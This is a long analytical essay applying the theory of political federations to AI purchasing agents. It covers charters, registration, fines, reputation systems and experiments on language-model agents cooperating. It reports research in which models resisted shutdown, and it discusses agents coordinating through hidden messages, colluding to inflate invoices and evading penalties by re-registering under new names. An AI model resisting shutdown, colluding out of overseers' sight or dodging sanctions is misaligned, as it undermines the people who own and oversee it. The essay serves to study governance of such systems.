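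Ten years later, Bednar suggested that something like loyalty might come from watching courts, parties and governments argue over who may do what. Through that experience, people's views of the boundaries may converge. They can still disagree about policy, but once they agree on what a serious breach would look like, they can punish a government that commits one and leave smaller disputes to the courts. This agreement is close to Weingast's focal point, except that it comes from practice, so a new federation can't have it at the founding, however well written its charter is.

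The idea is hard to test, since people may be loyal to a federation because it has worked well. A survey that finds strong loyalty in Switzerland and weak loyalty in a failing federation can't show whether loyalty or success came first.

### Clear text or careers?

Weingast, like Filippov and colleagues, thinks that officials obey a constitution only when obeying serves their interests. In Weingast's model, it does so because citizens recognise a breach and act together against it, so a clear text is very valuable. Filippov and colleagues think politicians mostly restrain themselves because their careers depend on both levels of government, and that the text matters less.

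The Soviet Union helps separate these views, because its constitutional text stayed much the same while politicians' careers came to depend on different people. Soviet constitutions gave every republic the right to secede, but for decades, while the Communist Party controlled promotion everywhere, no republic tried to use it. Filippov and colleagues argue that the mechanisms that held the Soviet Union together paralleled those of democratic federations. In 1990 the republics' leaders began to depend on their own voters, and many found that they gained by defying Moscow. By the end of 1991 the union had dissolved. This favours the argument about careers, though the party also controlled the army and the police, so fear may explain as much as ambition.

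In the United States, a written limit once failed to unite the members. In 1798 Congress made it a crime to publish false and malicious criticism of the government, although the First Amendment forbade laws "abridging the freedom of speech, or of the press". The legislatures of Kentucky and Virginia asked the other states to join their protest, and none did. The law was aimed mainly at editors who supported Thomas Jefferson's party, and the party's opponents controlled many of the other legislatures, so the law favoured them much as the discount favoured the retailers. It expired in 1801, after Jefferson's party had won the elections of 1800, and Congress did not renew it.

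Weingast's defenders can answer that the text wasn't clear enough, since many lawyers thought freedom of the press ruled out only censorship before publication. They could add that the quarrel helped to produce the missing agreement. Mittal and Weingast judge that, apart from slavery, American democracy was self-enforcing by about 1800. But if agreement came only after a quarrel and an election, the text alone did not create it.

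Belgium is a harder case for the argument about careers. Its main national parties split along language lines between the late 1960s and 1978, so most Flemish politicians have no voters to lose in French-speaking Wallonia, yet the country is still together. Filippov and colleagues could reply that they set out to explain stability, and that they don't call a state stable if it has an active and viable secessionist movement, as Belgium does. That is fair, but it means party systems may better explain how calm a federation is than whether it survives. A common explanation for Belgium's survival is that neither side is willing to give up Brussels, an obstacle to leaving that no party or charter created.

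## Who would cede authority: the agent, its owner or its developer

A canton that joins a federation has land, taxpayers and a government that outlasts its politicians, so it is clear who is joining. This is less clear with the twelve purchasing agents, because the agent, its owner or its developer could sign the charter. Who should sign depends on what each would give up and gain, and on whether the other members could rely on its promise.

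### Three candidates

An agent has little of its own to give up. Its owner lends it the power to place orders and can take that power back at any time. It can't legally own money, so someone else pays any fine imposed on it. Its promises are weak because its owner can rewrite its instructions or switch it to a different model.

It can even be hard to tell which agent made the promise. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib imagine a household in 2030 that lets an AI assistant speed up its internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and uses small, cheap agents to examine nearby routers. Three months later the FBI calls, because the household has been using a defence contractor's network. The small agents no longer exist, and nobody can identify the agent that, according to the log, approved the connection. If that agent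 had signed a federation's charter, the other members would have no way to hold it to the terms.

The owner has a bank account and a legal name, and it usually expects to be in business next year. It would give up the final say over fees, fines and which suppliers are barred, and would gain from lower fraud. Because a firm uses an agent to avoid making every decision itself, it can't guarantee that the agent will never break the rules, but it can guarantee to pay when that happens.

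Unlike the agent or its owner, the developer can change the conduct of every agent that runs on its model by retraining the model. If it ceded authority, it would lose some control over its product but gain customers who trust its agents. However, it usually knows little about what each owner wants, and it may supply the agents for both the buyer and the seller in the same deal. If it has published its model for anyone to run, it can't stop people from removing the safeguards. Its reach is also a danger. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, warn that a single flaw can appear in every copy of an agent at once. Twelve firms whose agents share a model might therefore all break the charter in the same week.

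| Candidate | What it would give up | What it would gain | What it can credibly promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Choices its owner has lent it | Nothing it can own | Very little |
| Owner | The last word on fees, barred suppliers and fines | Less fraud | To pay for what its agent does |
| Developer | Some control over its model | Customers who trust its agents | To train its model to follow the rules |

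The owner looks like the natural member, at least of a charter about money. The developer's promise is a useful addition but can't replace the owner's. Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, makes a similar point about buildings where the agents of tenants, landlords and operators share one heating system. Training shapes the dispositions of one model, whereas a charter has to bind every agent regardless of its maker or inclinations.

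### An agent that will be gone next month

If each $1,000 spent prevents $1,500 of fraud, the service has to spend at least two thirds of each fee to keep the firms in. But it stays honest only if that share is no higher than its discount factor, so no share meets both conditions when the discount factor is below two thirds.

Short-lived agents can push the weight the service gives to future fees below that level, because that weight includes the chance that the customer will still be there next month. Suppose the service values next month's dollar at 95 cents, but each agent is a separate customer with only a 60 per cent chance of surviving the month. The service values each dollar of that customer's next fee at 57 cents, and does better by pocketing this month's fee. If instead the firm is the customer, replaces agents under the same account and has a 98 per cent chance of staying, the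 figure rises to 93 cents, which leaves plenty of room for a bargain. The agents' own impatience hardly matters once the service can fine them.

The service might also stay honest with a series of short-lived agents if new agents knew how it had treated earlier ones. But someone would have to keep a record that outlasts the agents.

Agents might have longer time horizons than they seem to if they act to protect their copies. Arbel and colleagues cite tests in which models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when their instructions said that no other copy existed. Concern for copies is a weak basis for a charter, though, since it may vary from model to model.

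Arbel and colleagues would rather create a lasting party by law. Their proposal, published by the Institute for Law and AI in March 2026, is for an "algorithmic corporation", a company that people own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts, and sue and be sued. The owner would register it publicly and give an AI manager a cryptographic key, a secret code that proves who is acting. The manager could then issue limited passes to other agents. One pass might let an agent inspect the household's network settings but not change them, and another might let an agent spend up to $100. Whatever an agent did with the key or a pass would count as the company's act, and the company couldn't defend itself by saying that a subordinate had exceeded its instructions. Agents could come and go, as employees do, while the company remained.

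This would link every act to a human owner, which Arbel and colleagues call "thin" identity. They also want "thick" identity, a way to pick out a unit with steady goals that the law can reward and punish directly. They argue that an AI system needs money and computing power for almost any goal, and that only the company could hold either. The manager would therefore share its key only with systems it expected to pursue the same goals. Managers that chose badly would lose their companies' assets and go out of business. The surviving companies would behave like single agents, and a court could deter them with fines without knowing the goals of any system inside.

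Such a company would clearly be a better member of the twelve firms' federation than a bare agent. But Arbel and colleagues concede in a footnote that the owner might take out all the assets as dividends and close the company, so its horizon is only as long as the owner wants. The argument about goals also depends on market selection, which works through companies failing, and a manager that gives its key to the wrong system could cheat many trading partners before the company goes bankrupt. The scheme is also still a proposal. The nearest existing laws that Arbel and colleagues cite are in Wyoming and Tennessee, which recognise organisations that govern themselves through software.

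### Fines and new names

The $4,000 fine makes up for catching only a quarter of missed payments, but only if the service can collect it. Suppose an agent has deposited only $500 and can return tomorrow under a new name. If caught, it loses at most $500, whatever fine the charter sets, so its expected fine is $125 and it gains by skipping the fee. Expelling it or giving it a bad rating adds only the cost of the new name. Either the deposit has to cover the whole fine, or the agent's name has to be traceable to someone who can't change names so easily.

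In the story about the internet connection, the breach came to light after three months. By then, an agent that had collected its deposit when it shut down could no longer have been penalized. The service would have to hold the deposit for longer than most agents last, so somebody else would have to collect it.

The algorithmic corporation only partly solves this, because Arbel and colleagues would give its owners limited liability. An owner who put $500 into the company would normally lose no more than $500, just like the agent with the small deposit. Courts can already reach an owner's other assets when a company has too little capital or hides a fraud, and Arbel and colleagues want them to do so readily with algorithmic corporations. Their public register would also let a supplier see that the owner of a new company had just closed an old one, if the supplier could look up the owner's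 name.

*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, April 2026) proposes an economy of agents with different owners that runs on a blockchain, a shared public ledger whose entries are very hard to alter. The agents propose and vote on rules for particular jobs, such as budgets and deadlines. These rules become contracts that software carries out automatically, and people judge disputes. Every agent has a registered owner, who also owns any agent or tool it creates. Owners put up a stake, and when an agent cheats, the fine comes out of its owner's stake.

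The link to an owner matters because AgentCity would pay agents according to their reputation. A new agent starts with a score of 0.5. Pay ranges from 75 per cent of the normal rate for the worst reputation to 125 per cent for the best, and an agent halfway up the scale earns the normal rate. If the scale runs from 0 to 1, a newcomer earns the normal rate, so an agent with the worst reputation could raise its pay by a third by returning as a newcomer. The stake and the link to the owner prevent this. But the registrar that makes the link is also an AI agent, which Ruan and Zhang treat as trustworthy in this version of the design.

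Voting raises the same problem, because AgentCity gives each agent one vote, whatever its stake or reputation. An owner who could afford stakes for forty agents would have forty votes. The system would flag agents that rank proposals in suspiciously similar ways, but Ruan and Zhang accept that it could miss small groups, or groups that coordinate only on important votes. A rule of one vote per owner would be harder to exploit.

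Ghoroghi notes a more basic limit of sanctions, which work only if agents value what the institution controls. The alternative is to prevent breaches. In a building, software could check each command before it reaches the heating system and block forbidden ones. The twelve firms could have their payment system refuse any order to a barred supplier, and that rule would hold without a deposit or a long horizon. But software can block only what it can recognise in advance, and it can't tell from an order that the supplier will ship short. The checking software can also be wrong, so Ghoroghi wants rules about who audits it and how to appeal. The firms would also worry, because a service that can stop any payment has much more power over them than one that can only send a fine.

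### Seeing a breach

Better detection would let the firms use smaller fines and deposits. Violations are easier to detect among agents than among provinces, because agents act through software that can record every step.

AgentCity would require each agent to submit a cryptographic fingerprint of its log before anyone assesses its work, so that the agent can't rewrite the log later without detection. It would then compare the agent's behaviour with its usual pattern, and have several agents do the most valuable tasks independently and compare the results. Ruan and Zhang give a condition for deterrence that closely resembles the one in the repeated-game model. The chance of detection, times the stake, times the share of the stake that a cheat forfeits, must exceed what the agent could gain by cheating. With invented figures, if the chance of detection is 50 per cent and a cheat forfeits 80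 per cent of its stake, a $5,000 stake deters any theft worth less than $2,000. That would be ample for an agent that might skip a $1,000 fee, but far too little for one that places orders worth $100,000.

These records show only what passes through the system, which Ruan and Zhang assume includes every economically significant step. But a purchasing agent and a supplier's agent could agree by ordinary message to inflate an invoice and split the difference, and the ledger would show a normal sale. Reid and colleagues include agents coordinating through hidden messages among the dangers they consider. They also point out that some failures come from the way agents interact and have no single culprit. If all twelve agents reacted to the same rumour by cancelling orders from an honest supplier, and the supplier went bankrupt, perfect logs would show what happened, but the service would still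 have nobody to fine.

Comparing several agents' results can fail, as Ruan and Zhang acknowledge, because agents that run on the same model may make the same mistake and appear to confirm one another. A charter could require the checkers to run on models from different developers.

The April 2026 version of AgentCity presents a design and a plan for testing it. Ruan and Zhang had run only small pilots, with five agents and mock contracts, and the main experiments were still in progress. They planned to run 200 agents for 200 rounds under four arrangements, from no rules to the full system, and to test groups of up to 1,000. Halfway through, they would add fifteen hostile agents and remove twenty reputable ones. They predicted that the full system would complete more than 80 per cent of its projects, and that agents without rules would complete less than 40 per cent.

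Even if these predictions come true, the experiment will not test an important part of the argument. Ruan and Zhang expect owners who lose money to bring their agents into line, which is how they think a large group of strangers' agents could become trustworthy. But their planned experiment simulates the ownership and replaces the human judges with fixed rules. It could show that the incentives work on simulated agents, but not that a busy firm would notice a fine and act on it.

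### What an agent leaves behind

Moving an agent to another platform may take minutes, but its customers, ratings and deposit are harder to move, so they make up most of the exit cost. In the repeated-game model, an exit cost weakens the charter only if the centre collects it. The service would collect it if it charged a departing firm for a copy of its ratings, but not if the ratings simply lapsed.

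The design of the register affects how easily an agent can leave a marketplace. Arbel and colleagues want a public register of algorithmic corporations, which either the states or the federal government could run. A company that left one marketplace would keep its name, assets and contracts. AgentCity's reputation scores belong to AgentCity, so an agent with the best possible score that moved to a rival market and started again at the normal rate would lose a fifth of its pay. Its owner might put up with a good deal of bad treatment before moving it.

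Because copying is cheap, an owner also doesn't have to choose between staying and leaving, as a province does. It can keep a well-behaved agent inside the federation and run a copy outside that buys from the suppliers the service has barred. Arbel and colleagues argue that an algorithmic corporation has to pay for the computing power each copy uses, and that sellers of computing power would rather deal with a registered company they can sue. That would limit how many copies the corporation makes in secret, but it does little to stop a human owner from paying for an unregistered agent directly.

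### A centre with something to lose

If an AI agent ran the service, it might not last until next month, and it would have nothing of its own to forfeit. AgentCity leaves the final judgement to a panel of at least five people. Each member posts a stake, none may have ties to a participating agent, and a two-thirds vote of the panel can take away a member's stake.

Ruan and Zhang calculate that bribing enough of the panel would cost between 67 and 80 per cent of the project's value, and conclude that bribery would be irrational. That holds only if the briber could steal less than the bribes cost. Someone who could capture the whole value would still gain between 20 and 33 per cent of it. To prevent this, the stakes would have to be larger or the projects hard to steal in full.

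A centre also needs enough income to want to stay in business. By Ruan and Zhang's own estimate, AgentCity's treasury would take in about $51,000 a month and pay out $98,700 under the default settings. They say the people in charge could adjust the settings to restore the balance. Until they did, the centre would be drawing down its reserves, and a centre that expects to run out of money has less reason to protect its reputation.

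The panel can also amend the constitution, but the agents can't, since they vote only on the rules for particular jobs. This gives the panel too much power for the centre of a federation. Ghoroghi's definition of a constitution for agents requires its rules to be harder to amend than ordinary ones. AgentCity meets that requirement for the agents, but the owners would have to trust the panel.

Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute prepared a typology of such arrangements for the Australian government in August 2026. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. In open environments, agents meet strangers and no single authority governs them all. Under federated governance, which falls between these, several organisations put their agents under shared rules. The participants may agree on the rules among themselves, or a mediating party, such as a marketplace operator,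 may set them.

This difference between participants and operators matches the one between bottom-up and top-down federations in de Figueiredo and Weingast's model, where a centre that designs itself takes more power than the members would have chosen. So the twelve firms should expect worse terms if the marketplace writes the charter than if they write it together, although the marketplace may be able to start sooner. The word "federated" is also broader here than in political science. An operator that can rewrite its terms at will is closer to the government of a unitary state, and an agreement that no common body enforces is an alliance. Reid and colleagues also set aside cases in which a human owner breaks the agreed rules, which are the cases that decide whether a federation lasts.

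### Owners who would rather stay out

Registration alone can't stop a firm from free-riding by never joining. Suppose the service spends $750 of each $1,000 fee, each $1,000 spent still prevents $1,500 of fraud, and all twelve firms share the benefit whether or not they join.

| Firms that join | Monthly gain of a member | Monthly gain of a firm that stays out |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | $125 | – |
| 11 | $31 | $1,031 |
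| 10 | –$63 | $938 |

Each firm would most like to be the only one outside. If two firms leave, the other ten lose money and will want to leave as well. The charter therefore needs a benefit that outsiders can't have, such as access to the list of vetted suppliers or a rule that suppliers deal only with members.

Other owners would stay out because they have something to hide. Arbel and colleagues add that even a careful owner prefers, other things being equal, that nobody can trace its agents, since any agent might cause harm for which the owner would have to pay. Some of those who deal with agents prefer this too. A money launderer wants an anonymous partner, and a platform that earns fees from unregistered agents may choose not to ask who owns them. An agent may also harm someone who has no deal with it, such as a pedestrian hit by a car it is driving, who never had a chance to check its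 registration.

For these reasons Arbel and colleagues doubt that enough owners will register voluntarily. They want the law to require registration for agents that take significant actions in public, and to make businesses check that an agent is registered, as banks have to check their customers. A business that failed to check might share liability for any harm the agent caused. To make registration easier for honest owners to accept, they would ordinarily show the other party only the company's credentials and reveal its owner only if investigators required it, just as a shop accepts a credit card without knowing much about the cardholder.

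The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has argued for banning businesses run by algorithms because they would mostly be useful to criminals. Such businesses could also register wherever the rules were weakest. Arbel and colleagues reply that countries with large markets could make registration a condition of trading there or buying computing power. That is plausible for big commercial agents but would be harder to apply to people who run personal agents at home. Reid and colleagues observe that no risk department has to approve personal agents.

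Ghoroghi borrows an idea from the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock that helps to predict who would join a federation willingly. People who disagree about particular outcomes may still agree on general rules if they don't know what position they will be in later. A firm that might be defrauded next year, or falsely accused of fraud, has reason to want both strong enforcement and fair hearings. A firm that already knows its agent profits from loose rules doesn't face that uncertainty. The best time to write a charter may therefore be early, before owners know who would win and lose under it. But in mid-2026, Reid and colleagues found that most of the businesses they consulted kept their agents inside the firm or gave them narrow tasks with customers, so few of those owners yet had much reason to join.

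## Do AI agents pull together against a rival or a common danger?

Owners who see little reason to join a federation today might change their minds if they faced a danger none of them could handle alone, as Riker's theory would lead us to expect. The closest evidence comes from experiments on agents that run on language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Researchers put these agents under pressure from a rival team, a shared loss or a shortage.

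### Two teams of three

In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, had six agents play it in pairs for many rounds, and either player could walk away after any round. Two cooperators earned 3 points each, and two cheats earned 1 each. When a cheat met a cooperator, the cheat earned 5 and the cooperator earned nothing. The agents knew the moves only as "action a" and "action b", so that the words would not push them towards cooperating.

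Tonini and Galke ran tournaments of six agents, all using the same small open model (Qwen3, Phi4 or Cogito). Some tournaments had no teams, and each agent played all the others. Others had two competing teams of three, and agents played only members of the other team. A third kind had the two teams, but each agent played all the others. They ran five tournaments of each kind with each model.

| Share of moves that were cooperative | No teams | Rivals only | Teammates and rivals |
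|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Phi4 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| Cogito | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.55 |

Qwen3 and Phi4 cooperated most in the combined version, mainly because they cooperated with their teammates. Cogito cooperated most when it met only rivals. It also did worst on questions about the rules and its opponents' behaviour, so Tonini and Galke suspect it didn't understand the game well.

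However, the agents' instructions changed along with the rivalry. Each agent's goal was the highest personal score without teams, the highest group score with rivals only, and both in the combined version. The group score was the sum of the team's points, so two teammates added 6 points to it if both cooperated, 5 if one cheated the other, and 2 if both cheated. An agent that followed its instructions would therefore cooperate with teammates even without a rival team. Separating the two causes would require giving a team the same goal but no rival.

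The first moves are also ambiguous. Agents didn't know in the first round whom they were playing, yet Qwen3 cooperated in 39 per cent of first moves in the combined version and 27 per cent without teams, and Phi4 in 43 and 29 per cent. Rivalry may make agents more generous to strangers, or they may have cooperated more because two of the five opponents each agent met in the combined version were its teammates.

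### What the human experiments add

Tonini and Galke took their idea from research on people. *Super-additive cooperation* (Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues, 2024) simulated the evolution of cooperation in populations divided into groups. When members of a group dealt with one another repeatedly but groups did not compete, cooperation appeared and then collapsed. Players who answered small favours with larger ones and large favours with smaller ones spread, then gave way to players who always returned less than they got. Competition between groups without repeated dealings usually failed to sustain cooperation too, because the groups soon became so similar that it mattered little which of them won. Combining repeated dealings with group competition sustained cooperation within groups under a wide range of conditions. Unlike the agents in Tonini and Galke's rivals-only tournaments, members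 of competing groups in these simulations also dealt with their own side.

Efferson and colleagues then ran an experiment with two communities in the Western Highlands of Papua New Guinea. Each participant got about half a good day's wage and could send some of it to a partner, who received double. People sent more to members of their own community and answered their generosity with more generosity. This fits the simulations, but the communities were about 30 kilometres apart, had no memory of fighting each other, and did not compete in the experiment, so the result does not show that a threat makes people favour their own group.

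In *Between-group competition and human cooperation*, competition sharply raised what people gave to their own group, even when the groups changed every round. But Böhm and Rockenbach (2013), in *The Inter-Group Comparison*, found that people also gave more when they could only see how another group was doing and had no conflict with it. Majolo and Romero (2018), in *No unique effect of intergroup competition on cooperation*, discuss evidence that giving a group a target to reach raises cooperation as much as giving it a rival. People may therefore pull together because they have a score to beat or a goal to meet, without fearing anyone.

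### A disaster the group can prevent

A group can also face a danger that doesn't come from a rival. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested this with a game from earlier research on how groups decide about climate change. Six players start with 40 units each and pay 0, 2 or 4 into a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, they keep what they have left. If it falls short, a disaster may wipe out all their savings, and the players know how likely that is.

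Each player starts with 40 units and keeps 20 after paying an equal share of the target. If nobody pays and the risk is 10 per cent, each keeps 36 on average, so the group does better by not paying. At 90 per cent, each keeps only 4 on average, so the group does better by paying. The two choices give the same average at 50 per cent. However, no player gains by paying alone, because 40 units can't reach the target.

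Huynh and colleagues ran groups of six copies of the same model at eleven levels of risk, from zero to certainty. They tested five commercial models of the kind a firm might use to run many agents.

| Model | Average paid per agent when there was no risk | Games that reached the target | Average expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 98% | 18.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 100% | 20.0 |
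| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 70% | 19.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 2% | 10.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 100% | 5.0 |

The best possible average payoff was 25.5. All the models except Grok 4.20 paid roughly an equal share at every positive level of risk, and all except GPT-5.6 Luna paid even when there was no risk and paying had no benefit. Human groups that played by the same rules in an earlier experiment reached the target in half their games when the risk was 90 per cent and in none when it was 10 per cent.

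Caution might justify paying to avoid even a small risk, but it can't explain paying when the risk is zero. The agents' instructions partly explain those payments. When Huynh and colleagues told the agents that only their own cash mattered, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite paid almost nothing at zero risk. But they still paid a full share at 10 per cent, and only GPT-5.6 Luna clearly responded to the level of risk, paying 7.7 units at 10 per cent and 20.1 at 90. When asked separately, three of the models could usually identify which choice paid better, yet they played much the same way at low and high risk.

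These results fit the threat view poorly, because most of the agents were not reacting to the threat. They also weaken the case for a central authority. In Niou and Ordeshook's model, states federate only when an alliance would not be enough. Agents that contribute their share unprompted already make good allies.

Mixed-model groups were less reliable. Groups of six Gemini agents always reached the target, but when Qwen3-235B replaced one of the six, only 11 of 30 games succeeded. Qwen3-235B typically contributed 2 units a round for nine rounds and then nothing in the last. Huynh and colleagues calculated that 92 per cent of the failed mixed games involving Qwen3-235B would have succeeded if it had also contributed 2 in the last round. A federation whose centre collected contributions automatically would have secured that last one, but the agents had no way to set one up.

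Owners could make this problem worse. Within one group, agents that contribute less end up with more, so an owner who compares them will be tempted to switch to the model that contributes least. Huynh and colleagues simulated this with the payoffs they had measured. When owners in a single group of six copied whichever model earned more, Qwen3-235B spread the most, and at 90 per cent risk groups reached the target only 47 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent if owners chose models at random. In a population of thirty that mixed freely, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite spread the most at moderate and high risk. Owners who compare results across many groups may therefore choose better partners than owners who look only at their own group.

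### Rescuing agents that run out of energy

In *The Energy Society*, Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli (2026) gave each of five agents an energy budget that fell whenever the agent generated text. The agents ran on small models, the larger of which used more energy per word. They earned energy by answering exam questions. An agent that ran out stopped working until another agent donated energy to it.

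When each agent's goal was to maximise its own energy, none donated, although the two agents on the largest models ran out of energy in every run. When the goal was to maximise everyone's energy, 29 per cent of the Gemma agent's actions were donations, and three others donated less often. Almost all the donations went to the two agents on the largest models and kept them working for about five more of the thirty rounds. But those two used more energy than they gained, and the Gemma agent ran out in two of the five runs.

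Hansen and colleagues also tried charging all the models the same price per word. No agent ran out, and none donated, whatever its goal. When they halved the number of questions instead, agents with selfish goals still gave nothing. So danger led agents to help each other, but only when they had been told to care about the whole group. The twelve purchasing agents would have no such instructions, since each would work for its own firm.

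Before choosing an action each day, the agents could also give one another non-binding recommendations. Without this discussion, the number of times per run that several agents chose the same question and split the reward rose from about 13 to 21 among selfish agents, and from about 9 to 21 among agents with the shared goal. Non-binding discussion was enough for the agents to divide up the work, and an alliance could provide that as well as a federation.

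### Did any agent hand authority to a centre?

In the experiments so far, agents could cooperate, pay or donate, but could not create a common authority, so the results can't confirm or refute Riker's claim about why federations form. The experiments do test one of its premises, that danger makes members more willing to make sacrifices for the group, and they give it only limited support.

Two other experiments come closer. In *Artificial Leviathan*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024) put nine agents, all running on the older GPT-3.5 model, in a world where they could farm, trade or rob one another. An agent facing a robber could fight back or submit permanently. An agent that submitted let the robber take what it liked and expected protection from other robbers in return. In all four baseline runs, every agent eventually came under a single ruler, in one case on day 21. Across 85 runs, robberies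 fell from 39 per cent of actions before a single ruler emerged to under 4 per cent afterwards.

So agents gave up authority because of danger, but the danger came from one another and the arrangement was not a federation. A ruler who can take anything from subjects who can never leave has no limits, so this looks more like conquest than a federal bargain. The rules also produced much of this outcome. When an agent submitted to a new ruler, all its followers automatically did too. The instructions also limited whom agents could rob after submitting, which probably accounts for some of the fall in robberies.

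In Dai and colleagues' experiment, agents were slower to come under one ruler when they could recall only the previous day. They took more than 90 days on average, apparently because they kept forgetting what they had lost by fighting. Agents that start each task with no memory of earlier ones may be similarly slow to see the value of a central authority.

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) gave groups of five agents a shared lake to fish. Some groups could also pass laws by majority vote, written as short computer programs that software then enforced. A law could cap catches, move money or expel a member. When fish were plentiful, 75 per cent of the groups that could make laws got through all twelve rounds without anyone starving, compared with 52.5 per cent of the groups that could not. When fish were only just sufficient on average,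 5 per cent of each kind of group did so. When the lake could not feed all five agents, 2.5 per cent of the groups that could make laws did so, and none of the others.

The benefit of common rules disappeared as fish became scarcer, though it should have grown if danger makes such rules more valuable. Even the gain in good times could be chance, given how many comparisons Rehm made. When fish were scarcest, a group had to expel somebody or live off savings that it often did not have. Agents often proposed expulsions, but across all three levels of scarcity they passed only 1.6 per cent of those whose preview named the victim. When Rehm replayed one such law, agents voted for it 8 per cent of the time if it named a victim at once and 55 per cent if the expulsion would happen later. This fits Buchanan and Tullock's idea that people agree on rules more easily before they know who will lose by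 them.

Rehm also tried letting one agent pass laws alone. Survival in the worst case rose from 2.5 to 15 per cent, which could again be chance. But Rehm had appointed that agent, just as he had set up the voting system for the others, so the agents decided their laws but not whether to have a lawmaker. Rehm notes that agents did elect leaders in an earlier fishing experiment by Faulkner and colleagues, but each agent still chose its own catch.

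### An experiment that would test the threat view

A direct test could adapt the disaster game. Six agents running on different models would each aim to maximise their own owner's payoff. Before playing, they would choose between no agreement, non-binding pledges, and a centre that takes 2 units from every member in each round. The centre would start only if all six joined, and running it would cost each agent 1 unit.

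| Expected payoff per agent | Risk of 10% | Risk of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody pays | 36 | 4 |
| All pledge and keep their word | 20 | 20 |
| The centre collects | 19 | 19 |

Agents that respond to danger should refuse to join the centre when the risk of disaster is 10 per cent. When the risk is 90 per cent, they should join if they expect someone to break a pledge, and otherwise refuse and keep the extra unit that joining requires. The experimenter should also offer the centre at zero risk. An agent that joins then is probably just agreeable, like the models that contributed to prevent a disaster that could not happen.

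Riker also claimed that military danger does something that economic gain cannot. One could test this by presenting the same numbers to half the groups as an opportunity. Their savings would have only a 10 per cent chance of paying out unless they built a trading network together, which would make the payout certain. If these groups set up centres as often as those facing a disaster, the threat matters only because of the gains at stake, as game theorists would expect. Other groups could face a rival team, with the side that has the smaller pool losing its savings to the other.

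After several games, the experimenter would remove the danger and let members leave. If Riker is right, members should start to leave only then. The agents would need to remember the earlier games. Some of them should run on the strongest models available, which none of the experiments above used. The results would still describe only agents, though in practice their owners would decide whether to sign a charter. A second round could put people in charge of the agents and let them overrule an agent's decision to join.

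## Do AI agents accept an enforcer, and does a written charter bind them?

People who are wary of an enforcer at first may change their minds after living without one. In a 2006 study by the economists Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach, players of a public goods game chose in every round which of two groups to join. Members of only one group could punish and reward one another after seeing who had contributed. Even players who had first preferred the other group drifted towards this one. By the last rounds about 93 per cent had joined it, and hardly any of its members were free-riding.

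Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, repeated this with language models. Seven agents played 15 rounds. In each round, each agent picked a group, received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into its group's project. The experimenters multiplied the project's tokens by 1.6 and split them equally among the group's members. In the punishing group, a member could then pay 1 token to either give another member 1 token or make another member lose 3.

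If all seven agents join that group and six contribute everything, the seventh gains about 15 tokens by contributing nothing, but loses 18 if each of the others spends one token on punishing it. However, every member would rather let the others spend their tokens on punishment. The group also has no central authority, so an agent that joins accepts the risk of punishment without handing over any decisions.

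| Players | Chose the punishing group | Average contribution (out of 20) | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans (2006) | 93% in the final rounds | 18.3 | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.6% | 18.7 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.5% | 14.3 | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 97.5% | 13.7 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.9% | 14.9 | 0.50 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 100% | 11.1 | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 42.9% | 9.3 | 0.22 |
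| o1-mini | 28.0% | 5.4 | 0.60 |

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran these models in early 2025, five times each, and AI companies have released several generations since. The table leaves out two settings that the researchers could afford to run only once.

Agents that joined the punishing group did not always contribute more than those that stayed out. At medium effort, a setting that controls how long the model works on a problem before answering, o3-mini always joined and contributed about 11 tokens whatever happened. Its agents earned 41.5 tokens a round, compared with about 46.6 if nobody had punished anybody, and punishment barely changed their contributions. GPT-4o-mini often stayed out of the punishing group but contributed more than most models that joined.

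Every model rewarded more often than it punished, whereas the humans punished more often than they rewarded. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues suspect that the models may not understand deterrence. That may be right, but Llama, DeepSeek and GPT-4o had little reason to punish anyone, because their groups had no free-riders.

### Four ways to make cooperation pay

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately gave their agents no goal. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told theirs to score as many points as possible for themselves, much as a firm would normally tell its purchasing agent to get the best deal it can. They tested six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The models played one another in every combination and made more than 50,000 decisions. The four games included the prisoner's dilemma and a three-player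 public goods game. In all four, everyone does better if everyone cooperates, but players who consider only their own payoff end up cheating.

When the agents played each game just once, every model except GPT-4o cheated nearly every time, including models that answered without reasoning first. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had found free-riding mainly in reasoning models. The results may differ partly because their agents, unlike these, weren't told to be selfish. That instruction can't fully explain the cheating, since GPT-4o received it too and still cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

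Tewolde and colleagues then added arrangements that can give even selfish players a reason to cooperate. They scored the results on a scale where 0 is the outcome if everybody cheats and 1 is the outcome if everybody cooperates.

| Arrangement | How it works | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | Players meet once | 0.072 |
| Repetition | The same players meet again, with an 80% chance of another round each time | 0.587 |
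| Reputation, short record | Players change partners and see each new partner's recent moves | 0.321 |
| Reputation, long record | Players also see how the partner's earlier partners behaved, and so on | 0.227 |
| Mediation | Players may let a third party choose their moves | 0.695 |
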